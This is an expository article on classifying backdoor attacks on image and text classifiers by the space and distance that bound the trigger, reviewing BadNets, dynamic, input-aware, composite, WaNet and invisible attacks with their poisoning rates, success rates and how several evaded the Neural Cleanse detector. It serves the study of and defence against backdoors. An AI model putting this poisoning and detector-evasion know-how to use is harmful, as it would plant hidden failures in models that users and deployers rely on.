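# Classifying backdoor attacks on image and language models by the space they change and the measure that limits the change

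## What a backdoor is, and how space and distance classify it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a weakness that lets an attacker produce an output chosen beforehand by altering the input in one fixed way, called a trigger. The model works well on ordinary inputs. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort images or texts into a fixed set of classes, such as types of road sign or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. In a classifier, the output the attacker chooses is one of these classes, called the target class.

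The usual example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a classifier for U.S. street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, is on it. On signs without a sticker, accuracy dropped by less than 1%. A car that relied on this classifier could drive through the junction without stopping, and tests on ordinary photographs of signs would have given no reason to expect this.

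Gu and colleagues consider a victim who pays another company to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. The attacker therefore has to keep that accuracy high while making the network give the wrong answer when the trigger appears.

Data poisoning achieves both. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its predictions on a set of labelled examples lie close to the labels. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with the sticker on them to that set, labelled "speed limit". Weights that fit the enlarged set must both tell signs apart and detect the sticker. Gu and colleagues compare this to a pair of networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects only the trigger, with a last layer in which the trigger detector's output can override the classifier's. The customer specifies the network's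 structure, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training on the poisoned set finds weights that perform both tasks in one network. An attacker who controls the training can also change its settings or write the weights by hand.

Two percentages describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. ASR should be compared with a baseline, because random guessing among ten classes would put 10% of inputs in the target class, and a trigger may also mislead a model without a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on backdoors that are hard to detect, therefore also reports the rate for a comparable clean model on the same triggered images and treats the difference as the backdoor's effect.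 A trigger can be universal, meaning that it works on inputs of every class, or label-specific, meaning that it only has to work on one victim class, as the sticker does on stop signs.

### The proposal

Within five years of *BadNets*, researchers had made triggers out of stripes, reflections, photo filters, slight warps, rare words, invisible characters and whole rewritten sentences. A defence designed to find small patches has no obvious way to detect a photo filter, and building a separate detector for every new attack takes a lot of work.

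In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a November 2022 preprint, Tao, Wang and colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers universities classified 20 types of backdoor attack, 11 against image models and nine against text models. They grouped the attacks by the space in which they measured the trigger's change to the input and by the distance they used to keep that change small. They hoped that attacks in the same group would be alike enough for one method to find them all and another to repair the model.

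*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, is a revised version of the preprint, published at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) in 2024. Both versions argue that backdoors also occur in models that nobody has tampered with, which the preprint calls natural backdoors and the conference paper calls inherent backdoors. Both use "injected backdoor" for one that an adversary planted. The preprint covers 56 models and the conference paper 54, because the preprint included two models that analyse program code. The groups and their members did not change, although the text half of the table moved to an appendix.

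The idea of a backdoor without an attacker is slightly older than the classification. *DECK* (June 2022), a paper from the same group about triggers that alter the whole image, described natural backdoors in normally trained models. It also reported that these backdoors made clean models look poisoned in a series of detection contests run by IARPA, a U.S. intelligence research agency.

### Four properties

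Tao and colleagues require a backdoor to have four properties. Here f is the model, x is an input, y is its true class, and g is the trigger, a function that turns a clean input into a triggered one. L is the loss, which is close to zero when the model assigns almost all its confidence to the class in question and grows as that confidence falls. E is the average over the data, and η, τ and γ are small thresholds.

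Functionality means that the model is accurate on clean inputs:

E[ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ η

Exploitability means that triggered inputs end up in the target class, y_t:

E[ L(f(g(x)), y_t) ] ≤ τ, for x in the victim class

For a universal trigger, the average is taken over inputs of all classes instead of just the victim class. The inequality also requires the trigger to be uniform, because the average stays high unless the same g works on most of the victim class.

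The last property is stability of human perception. Let f_h be an imaginary function that classifies inputs as a person would. Then

E[ L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x)) ] ≤ γ

so a person puts the triggered input in the same class as the clean one.

Exploitability is a condition on average loss, whereas experiments report ASR, but a low average loss implies a high ASR. With the common cross-entropy loss, the loss on an input is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in the target class. If the model picks another class, p is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means that the model fails on at most about one input in ten, so the ASR is roughly 90% or higher. A high ASR does not guarantee a low average loss, because a few very confident failures can raise the average.

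A change can be visible and still leave human perception stable. A yellow patch on a photograph, for example, meets this condition as long as people still recognise what the photograph shows. Work on adversarial examples, which are small changes that make a model without a backdoor err, traditionally requires that people cannot see the change at all. The looser condition allows much more aggressive changes, and Tao and colleagues conclude that training a model to resist adversarial examples does not effectively remove its backdoors.

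They also rely on uniformity to separate backdoors from adversarial examples, since an attacker usually computes a new adversarial change for each input. This separation is weaker in theory than it appears, because the trigger g may be any function. Some attacks in their own collection use functions that give every image a different pattern in a different place, and an algorithm that computes a new adversarial change for each image is also a function of the image. Their search method excludes such algorithms in practice, because it only considers triggers of certain parametrised forms, fits them on a limited sample of images and then tests them on the whole test set.

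More contentiously, none of the four properties concerns where the backdoor came from. Gu and colleagues required the attacker's model to give a different answer from an honestly trained one, so by their definition an honestly trained model could not have a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) agrees, in a mathematical analysis of a linear classifier. If the trigger overlaps with the feature that separates the classes, and points in the right direction, the ASR can approach one without any poisoned examples, and the paper concludes that "this is not a backdoor". Under the four properties it is a backdoor, provided that people still classify the input as they did without the trigger.

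Tao and colleagues defend their choice by analogy with software, where a flaw is equally exploitable whether someone planted it or a programmer made a mistake. That seems right if the worry is what an attacker can do to a model in use, but it is less helpful to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. The choice also affects the arithmetic, because *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* subtracts a clean-model baseline, and that baseline is the quantity one looks for when searching for inherent backdoors.

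### A distance in place of a human judge

The function f_h does not exist. No program classifies exactly as people do, and a search through thousands of candidate triggers cannot stop to ask somebody about each. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the judgement with a measurement. One chooses a space, which they call the regulation space, a function h that maps every input into it, and a distance on that space, the metric. Stability of human perception then becomes

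distance(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

for some small β. In the simplest case h does nothing, the regulation space is the space of images, and the distance is the number of pixels that changed. The distance must obey three rules. Points at distance zero are the same point, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point never makes the trip shorter.

In April 2022, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* had already used closeness to define a backdoor. It defined a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One returns a model and a secret key, and the other uses the key to turn an input into a new one that is close to the original "in some meaningful metric", which the paper doesn't specify. Tao and colleagues sorted attacks by the choice of space and metric, and dropped the requirement that anyone hold a key.

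The bound is a substitute for human judgement, and it can fail in both directions. Adding a few dark pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, even though the change is small by pixel count. A warm photo filter changes nearly every pixel, but a dog in the photo is still recognizable as a dog. Filters are the reason for letting the regulation space differ from the image itself. Their effect is huge when measured pixel by pixel, but it can be modest in a space that describes a picture's overall style.

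The bound β also varies with the attack. When Tao and colleagues searched for inherent backdoors, they accepted any trigger no larger than the injected trigger of the same type. This limit was 6% of the pixels for the dynamic attack, which uses a patch that changes place and pattern from image to image, and 50% for the composite attack, which joins halves of two images. People might not still name the original class when half of the picture shows something else, and taking the bound from the attack doesn't show that they would.

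### Where the change happens and where one measures it

The input space is what the model takes in, and the regulation space is where one measures the change. Tao and colleagues add the perturbation space, where the attacker makes the change. For the sticker, all three are pixel space, because the model takes in pixels, the attacker alters pixels, and one measures the change by counting the altered pixels.

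In DFST, an attack that gives photographs a sunrise look, the model takes pixels as input, but the attacker makes the change in the latent space of a style-GAN, a generative network. The attacker alters the latent representation, the list of internal numbers from which the network generates an image. A separate, ready-made encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of features, extracts one list from the image before the change and another from the image after it. The size of the change is the distance between these two lists.

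The classification depends only on the regulation space. The invisible attack, which hides a short string of text in an image as faint noise, also works through a latent representation, but Tao and colleagues group it with pixel attacks because its change stays small in pixel space.

### Two triggers on four pixels

Most of the classification relies on three distances. Each measures the list of changes found by subtracting the clean input from the triggered one, entry by entry. L0 is the number of entries that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. L-infinity is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but it does obey the three rules for a distance.) For large images, L0 is more convenient as a share of all pixels, so a patch of 48 by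 48 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 has a size of 4.6%.

An image of four grey pixels shows how different distances can rank the same changes differently. Let x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A patch trigger sets the third pixel to 1.0, so the changes are (0, 0, 0.5, 0). A blend trigger mixes in 20% of the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0). The first pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. Calculating the other pixels the same way gives changes of (0.16, −0.10, 0.10, −0.16).

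| Trigger | Triggered image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | (0.20, 0.50, 1.00, 0.80) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blend | (0.36, 0.40, 0.60, 0.64) | 4 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The patch is the smaller trigger by L0, because it changes one pixel and the blend changes four. The blend is smaller by L-infinity, at 0.16 against 0.5, and also by L2. A search that can change at most one pixel can find the patch but not the blend. Capping the change in every pixel at 0.2 instead allows the search to find the blend and excludes the patch.

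A different regulation space gives different sizes again. For photo filters, Tao and colleagues mention a style space in which h reduces an image to the mean and standard deviation of its pixels (or of a network's internal activations). Computed from pixels, the pair is (0.500, 0.212) for the original, (0.625, 0.303) for the patched image and (0.500, 0.122) for the blended one. The L2 distance from the original is about 0.15 for the patched image and 0.09 for the blended one.

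Swapping the first and last pixels of the original gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the distance is zero, although two of the four pixels have changed by 0.6. Shuffling all the pixels of a real photograph into noise would also give a distance of zero. Unless h preserves the information people rely on, a small distance doesn't ensure that two images look alike to them. An encoder with many features preserves far more than the mean and standard deviation, but how much more depends on the encoder.

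The sizes that Tao and colleagues report need some care too. They describe the patch and the blend with one formula,

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ

which applies to each pixel separately. Here δ is the pattern, and the mask m gives the share of the original pixel that the pattern replaces. For attacks in the L-infinity group, Tao and colleagues in the preprint take the largest value of the mask as the trigger's size, where a strict reading of L-infinity would take the largest change in a pixel. The blend above would have size 0.20 by this rule, although no pixel moves by more than 0.16. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the mask can overstate the true change and never understates it. For the patch the gap is wider: its mask is 1 at the third pixel, and that pixel moves by only 0.5.

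Real attacks show similar disagreements. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared how several measures of stealth rank a set of backdoor attacks. It found that the measures are not interchangeable and that their agreement depends on the space of observation. Two feature-space measures ranked the attacks similarly, with an overall rank correlation of about 0.89, while agreement was weakest among parameter-space measures. Some of the measures concern traces inside the model rather than the size of the trigger, so they bear on Tao and colleagues' scheme only indirectly. Still, the disagreements make it hard to believe that a single scale of stealth could rank every attack.

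### The table

Each regulation space has a row in the classification, and each metric has a column. Image attacks fall into classes numbered I to IV, while text attacks fall into unnumbered groups.

| Regulation space | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel (images) | Class I: patch, dynamic, input-aware, composite | Class II: WaNet, invisible | Class III: blend, reflection, SIG | – |
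| Feature (images) | – | Class IV: filter, DFST | – | – |
| Character (text) | encoding | – | – | – |
| Token/word (text) | weight poisoning, TrojanLM, InsertSent, SOS | – | – | – |
| Syntactic (text) | BadNL, LWS | – | – | HiddenKiller, style transfer |

In Class I, the input-aware attack generates a new mask and pattern for each image. WaNet slightly bends the lines in an image. Reflection imitates a reflection in glass, SIG adds faint stripes, and the filter attack applies an Instagram-style filter.

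Among the text attacks, encoding attacks replace characters with look-alikes or insert invisible ones. Weight poisoning inserts rare strings such as "cf". TrojanLM generates a sentence that contains its trigger words and fits the surrounding text, whereas InsertSent and SOS add a ready-made sentence. BadNL and LWS replace words with synonyms. BadNL also includes some of the encoding attacks. HiddenKiller rewrites the sentence to follow a fixed grammatical template, and style transfer rewrites it in another style.

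An attack's place in the table records which distance it keeps small. This cannot always be determined from the triggered input, because every change to an image has an L0, an L2 and an L-infinity size. The four-pixel blend is smaller than the patch in both L2 and L-infinity, so the sizes alone do not determine whether it belongs in Class II or Class III. Tao and colleagues put blending in Class III because the attack limits the largest change. An attack can also keep two distances small. The altered inputs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* stay close to the originals in both L0 and L-infinity, so the attack could belong in two columns.

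Twelve of the 20 cells are empty. Tao and colleagues suggest that the feature-space L0 cell is empty because it is difficult to design a change to an image that shows up in only a few of an encoder's features. They don't explain the gaps in the text rows, but many of them follow from how the distances are calculated. A word is either changed or unchanged. If each changed word counts as 1 and each unchanged word as 0, L2 is the square root of L0 and L-infinity is 1 for any change, so neither adds information to L0. An empty cell is not evidence that models are safe from that kind of attack. The rows also don't cover every possible space. In the same study, Tao and colleagues tested a frequency space with the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) and found working triggers in it.

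The syntactic row fits the scheme least well. It includes BadNL and LWS because their synonyms preserve grammar, but the size of their changes is the number of words replaced. In their list of example sentences, Tao and colleagues give both attacks a syntactic perturbation space and a token/word regulation space. The regulation space is supposed to decide the row, so both attacks belong one row higher.

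HiddenKiller and style transfer rewrite the whole sentence, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of the change. Tao and colleagues propose using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is under a language model, or the number of grammatical errors. Neither is a distance by their three rules, because each scores a single sentence. Two sentences with nothing in common can have equal scores, which would put them at distance zero from each other. The table therefore gives a space for these paraphrase attacks but no metric that fits the definition.

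## Patches, moving patches and combined images

Class I contains attacks that limit how many pixels change and let each of those pixels change by any amount. Tao and colleagues put four attacks in it, and describe all of them with the stamping formula, already used above for the patch and the blend:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ

The mask m sets how much of each original pixel the pattern δ replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For a patch, the mask is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere.

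The size of the trigger is then roughly the share of pixels where the mask is above 0. It can be slightly less, because a white patch on a white wall changes nothing. The 48-by-48-pixel patch on a 224-by-224 photograph covers 2,304 of 50,176 pixels, or 4.59%, which agrees with the 4.6% that Tao and colleagues report. The patch looks larger than this percentage suggests, because it is more than a fifth as wide as the photograph.

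The four attacks differ mainly in whether the mask m and the pattern δ are constants or functions of the image.

### A fixed patch

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. They used two triggers in the bottom right corner: a single bright pixel, which is 0.13% of the image, and a small pattern of bright pixels. The mask and the pattern are constant for each trigger. They first checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

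The researchers planted the backdoor by adding stamped copies of randomly chosen images to the training set, and tested all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. With a single-pixel stamp, the network missed the chosen label on at most 0.09% of stamped images, an ASR of at least 99.91%. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to read every stamped digit as the next digit up, and it missed that label on an average of 0.56% of stamped images. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training data.

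Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 road sign images, which they sorted into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. Their three stickers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The dataset records a box around each sign, which they used to find the sign and scale the sticker to fit. The mask therefore depends on the image even in this simple attack, because a distant sign gets a smaller sticker in a different place. The boxes don't record the sign's angle, so Gu and colleagues couldn't tilt the sticker to match.

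The networks misclassified stop signs as speed limit signs 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs can understate the loss in accuracy for a single class. The network trained with the bomb correctly classified 76.3% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for an honestly trained network.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor worked even though the light and the camera determined how the note looked, but one photograph is weak evidence of how often it would.

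### A patch that moves

A defender who obtains one image stamped with a fixed patch can copy the patch onto other images, label them correctly and retrain the model to ignore it. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) therefore varies both the patch's pattern and its position.

The Random Backdoor, the simplest of three related attacks, fills a small square with new random pixel values for each image and puts it in one of a few permitted places. The second attack uses a Backdoor Generating Network, which turns a list of random numbers into a pattern. The attacker trains this network together with the classifier so that the patterns suit that classifier. In the third attack, the generating network also takes the attacker's target class as an input. Different patterns in the same position can then lead to different classes, whereas the first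 two attacks need separate positions for each class.

Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The ASR was about 100% on all three. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models that covered every class had a clean accuracy of 92% or slightly more, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

The third version needed a trigger on 30% of the MNIST training images for the ASR to reach 100%, and the ASR was lower with smaller shares. About 10% was enough when the attacker trained the generating network on CIFAR-10 beforehand and then only added stamped images to the MNIST training set. Patches of 5 by 5 pixels, or 3.2% of an MNIST image, worked every time, while smaller ones made the backdoor harder to learn and reduced clean accuracy.

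Although the patch is called "dynamic", the main experiments limited it to four positions. The attack worked just as well with eight or sixteen, but when Salem and colleagues let the patch appear anywhere, performance on both clean and triggered images dropped significantly.

Tao and colleagues describe this attack as using a fixed function to compute the pattern and position from the input image, but the original attack draws both at random, regardless of the image. One photograph can carry many different triggers. Salem and colleagues count this as an advantage because if a defender has seen one trigger, the attacker can generate another.

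In the definition of a backdoor, the trigger g takes an image and returns one triggered image. A random trigger fits this definition only if g also takes the random numbers as an input or the attacker fixes them in advance. Either change is easy to make, but the attack that Tao and colleagues describe is closer to the input-aware attack.

### A new patch for every image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) makes the trigger depend on the image. Each trigger is meant to work only on its own image. If someone copies it onto another image, the classifier should give the correct answer.

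Tao and colleagues describe the attack as using one network to produce the pattern and another to set its shape and position. In the formula, m and δ are both functions of x. They call these networks generative adversarial networks, but the generator that Nguyen and Tran describe is a plain encoder followed by a decoder, trained alongside the classifier.

Each time the training procedure reaches an image, it makes a random choice. With a probability of 10%, it stamps the image with its own trigger and changes the label to the target class. With another 10%, it stamps the image with a trigger made for a different image and keeps the correct label. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. Nguyen and Tran add a penalty, the diversity loss, equal to

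‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two different clean images, and g(x) and g(x′) are the triggers generated for them. The penalty is large when two unlike images get similar triggers. Without the penalty, the generator converges to a single trigger for every image.

The 10% is hard to compare with the 10% in *BadNets*, which stamped a fixed set of images once. This attack chooses the images again on every pass through the data, so after 22 passes about 90% of the images will have carried their own trigger at least once. The attacker also has to run the training, because the generator and the classifier are trained together.

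Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| ASR with the image's own trigger | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
| Accuracy with another image's trigger | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

The last row shows that the triggers mostly fail on images they weren't made for, though on CIFAR-10 a trigger borrowed from another image still lowers accuracy by about six points. When training left out borrowed triggers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with another image's trigger fell to around 10%, so a trigger made for one image worked on nearly all images.

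Tao and colleagues report that this trigger covers 2.8% of the pixels. TrojanVision's *dynamic*, a documentation page for a software version of the attack, lists a default mask density of 0.032, which would be about 33 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. This elaborate trigger therefore covers fewer pixels than many plain patches.

### Two classes in one picture

*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that trains models to respond to a combination of things they already recognise, so it needs no special pattern. For example, a face recognition model names person C whenever persons A and B appear together, whichever photographs of A and B are used.

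The simplest form of the attack joins half of one image to half of another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on backdoor detection, used the original code to train a CIFAR-10 model that labels a combined airplane and automobile as a bird. In the stamping formula, x is the airplane, δ is the automobile, and the mask is 1 over half of the image. The attack therefore changes half of the pixels, and δ can be any picture from the automobile class.

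Lin and colleagues combine the images with a program they call a mixer. For small images such as those in CIFAR-10, where the object fills most of the frame, the mixer joins half of one image to half of the other. For larger photographs of faces, it cuts out one face and pastes it beside the other.

Both methods leave a visible seam, which the model can learn as the trigger. When Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on only clean and combined images, it classified combined images as the target class, but often because of the seam. ABS, a scanner that searches for internal neurons that can force a particular output, recovered a straight line as the trigger. Lin and colleagues fixed this by adding training images that joined two images of the same class and kept the correct label. A seam could then appear in any class, so it no longer predicted the target.

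For the three image classifiers, these are the amounts of poisoned data and the results:

| Task | Poisoned images in training | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 of 55,000 (9.1%) | 82.7%, 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 820 of 36,108 (2.3%) | 94.5%, 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 467 of 600,433 (0.08%) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.3% |

The share of poisoned images varies so much because Lin and colleagues set it in inverse proportion to the number of classes, and the face model has 1,283 classes. The ASR is clearly lower than for the other three attacks. This seems natural because the model has to recognise two objects, each of which can appear in many views, before it gives the wrong answer, while a bright pixel in a dark corner always looks the same.

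These success rates are for images that contain only the two trigger classes. Lin and colleagues also tested a second mode on faces, in which they put A and B into the background of a photograph of somebody else, without covering that person's face. The model classified 81.7% of these images as C.

### What a count of pixels leaves out

L0 doesn't measure how much each pixel changes, so a Class I trigger can be small and still be the first thing people notice in the picture. The condition on human perception allows this. L0 also doesn't measure where the changed pixels are. A patch that covers 4.6% of a photograph does little harm in a corner but could completely hide a distant bird.

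Counting the changed pixels also doesn't show whether they lie together. Salem and colleagues point out that their triggers are square and could be printed and stuck to an object, whereas Nguyen and Tran's are scattered across the image. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign may have no way to alter the image file inside the car, so whether the trigger is a square or scattered dots matters more to that attacker than whether it changes 3% or 6% of the pixels.

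One of Salem and colleagues' experiments also produced a trigger that falls outside this class. They enlarged the pattern to cover a whole CIFAR-10 image and set the mask to 0.1 everywhere. The trigger was hardly visible, the ASR was still 100%, and clean accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 92% for the opaque version. Nearly every pixel changes, so no small L0 limit would allow this trigger, but no pixel changes by more than 0.1. By Tao and colleagues' rules, it belongs with the blend attack in Class III even though the same generating network produces it, so an attack's place in the table can depend on a single setting.

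The attacks were grouped so that one method might deal with every attack in a group, but the original papers give some reason to doubt this for the patch group. All three of the later attacks were designed to evade defences that worked against fixed patches. One such defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest fixed patch that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and repeats this for each class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, its anomaly score rises, and a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

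Neural Cleanse classified all of Salem and colleagues' models as clean. It also missed Nguyen and Tran's input-aware models and the composite backdoors in the object and traffic sign models. Lin and colleagues gave up on testing the face model after four days. When Nguyen and Tran trained an input-aware model without the borrowed triggers, the score rose to 9.43 and Neural Cleanse easily caught the backdoor. Tying each trigger to its image had protected the attack, and L0 doesn't measure that connection.

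This is evidence against Neural Cleanse more than against its class of scanners. Neural Cleanse assumes that m and δ are constant, while Tao and colleagues let both vary with the image in their own search. A detector can also ignore trigger size. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* describes one that uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly a network's internal features occur together. It flagged only the bird class in the composite CIFAR-10 model.

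### Whether half an image can be a small change

The composite attack is the hardest of the four to justify placing in Class I. Tao and colleagues give its size as 50%, against 6% for the patch and dynamic attacks in the same comparison, but the 50% is a by-product of cutting images in half. Lin and colleagues did not try to keep the trigger small. They write that their triggers "do not need to have a small size bound", because a picture of two familiar things looks natural however much of it they fill.

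The size wouldn't matter much if people still saw the original class, but they may not when a picture is half airplane and half automobile. Suppose the imaginary human classifier f_h assigns "airplane" a probability of 1 for the original picture, and assigns each of the two classes 0.5 for the combined picture. The cross-entropy loss on the combined picture is then about 0.69, far above the small threshold γ.

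One reply is that the bound was only meant to approximate human judgement. Tao and colleagues claim that a small distance in the regulation space implies stable perception, but not that a large distance implies unstable perception. A change to half the pixels could therefore still leave the class recognisable. This is correct, and the faces in the background are a good example, since the person in front remains in plain view.

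But the reply gives no reason to count the stitched images. If the distance is large, the rule doesn't determine whether people still see an airplane, so somebody has to show that in another way. Raising the limit to 50% would make the rule worse, because it would also allow a trigger that covers the whole airplane if the airplane fills no more than half of the picture.

Lin and colleagues' attack doesn't need people to see the original class in the triggered image. It would be enough to require that they do not see the *target* class. People may call the combined picture an airplane or an automobile, but they won't call it a bird, so the model is wrong to answer "bird". This weaker condition would still exclude a trigger that pastes half a bird over the airplane. Such triggers are a real concern for clean models, where Tao and colleagues found composite triggers with an average ASR of 99.95%.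 They called the result unsurprising, since half an image from another class is very likely to change the answer.

In some of Lin and colleagues' other experiments, the number of changed pixels is undefined. They trained object detectors to output "traffic light" when a person holds an umbrella overhead, and tested them on ordinary photographs of people with umbrellas. These photographs were unaltered, so there is no clean original to subtract. Pixel counts also don't apply to their attack on a news-topic classifier, which outputs "business" when a text moves from sport to world news. Like the stitched airplane, these attacks rely on a combination of familiar things. A regulation space that lists the objects or topics in an input would describe them more naturally. Adding an automobile to a picture of an airplane would then be a change of size one, however many pixels it affected.

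## Warps, hidden messages, blends, reflections and stripes

A patch changes a few pixels by a lot. The attacks in Classes II and III change nearly every pixel, mostly by a little, so the share of changed pixels would be close to 100% for all of them. Tao and colleagues therefore measure the size of the changes, using L2 for Class II (WaNet and the invisible attack) and L-infinity for Class III (blend, reflection and SIG).

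### Bending the picture

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes an attack that warps a picture without adding anything to it. The same two researchers had designed the input-aware attack a year earlier. They argue that people easily spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but tend to miss a slight warp, which neural networks detect easily.

The trigger is a warping field. For every pixel of the new picture, the field gives a nearby position in the original from which to take the colour. The attacker makes one field and uses it for every picture:

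1. Lay a grid of k × k control points over the picture, and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one for the horizontal shift and one for the vertical.
2. Divide all these numbers by their average size (ignoring signs) and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, so that every pixel gets a shift.
4. Trim any shift that would take a colour from outside the picture.

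Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine the trigger. If the units are pixels, as their description implies, the control points move half a pixel on average along each axis.

Such a shift usually lands between pixels, so the new colour is a weighted average of the neighbouring ones. Take a row of grey pixels that crosses an edge, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9). Taking each colour from half a pixel further right gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9). Only the pixel beside the edge changes, by 0.4. The warp would change nothing in a stretch of plain sky. The size of a WaNet trigger therefore depends on how many edges the picture contains and how sharp they are.

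The warping field has to bend the picture unevenly. If it only rotated or shifted the whole picture, the result could be identical to an ordinary photograph taken from another angle, and clean photographs would set off the backdoor.

Training on clean and warped pictures alone gave a high ASR, but the model had learned to detect small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, the defence that searches for unusually small patches, then found a trigger of scattered points and detected the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran solved this with a "noise mode", much like the borrowed triggers in their earlier attack. Each time they use a picture in training, they have a 10% chance of warping it with the attacker's field and changing its label to the target class, and a 20% chance of warping it with the same field plus a random offset at every pixel and keeping the correct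 label. Otherwise they leave it unchanged. Traces of warping now appear in every class, so they no longer predict the target. The resulting models passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with a randomly altered warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
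| CelebA (faces) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The random draw of the field hardly affects the ASR. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with its own field, had an average ASR of 99.4%. The strength and the grid size matter more. If either is too small, the warped pictures look so much like clean ones that their wrong labels act like labelling mistakes during training, and the ASR falls.

Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The ASR on the photographs was 96%, so a warp of this size can still trigger the backdoor after being photographed. Models don't seem to acquire this weakness by accident, since Tao and colleagues found only weak warp triggers in clean models.

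### Hiding a string in the picture

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) hide a short string in each picture, such as the name or number of the target class. Tao and colleagues cite this paper for the invisible attack.

Two networks do the work during preparation. An encoder takes a picture and the string and returns a picture that should look the same. A decoder tries to read the string back from it. Li and colleagues trained the two together on clean pictures, with a loss that adds up four parts:

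- the L2 size of the change to the picture (weight 2.0)
- LPIPS, which compares the two pictures by their activations inside a ready-made network (weight 1.5)
- the loss from a critic network, also meant to reduce visible distortion (weight 0.5)
- the decoder's errors in reading the string (weight 1.5).

The first three parts favour leaving the picture unchanged, and the last favours a mark that a network can read. The encoder balances them by adding faint noise that carries the string and depends on the picture's content, so the noise differs from picture to picture even though the string is always the same.

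After that, the attacker only needs the encoder. Li and colleagues encoded the string into 10% of the training pictures, labelled those pictures with the target class, and trained a classifier in the standard way. This attacker only has to supply data, unlike Nguyen and Tran's, who runs the training.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on the faces of 100 celebrities. The ASR was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces. Clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet and from 97.3% to 96.5% on the faces. Poisoning 2% of the pictures was enough for an ASR above 95% on both.

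They call the triggers sample-specific, but by their definition this only means that any two pictures get different noise, not that one picture's noise fails on another. When they added the noise made for one ImageNet picture to another, the ASR dropped to 23.3%. On the faces it was still 98.1%, so the face trigger is in practice close to a fixed pattern. They suggest this may be because faces are so alike.

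The classifier's output depends little on the image that carries the string. Li and colleagues encoded the string into images of random noise, and the ASR was 100% for the ImageNet model and 99.9% for the face model. An encoder trained on faces also worked on ImageNet, with an ASR of 99.4%, so an attacker can reuse one encoder on other datasets with the same image size.

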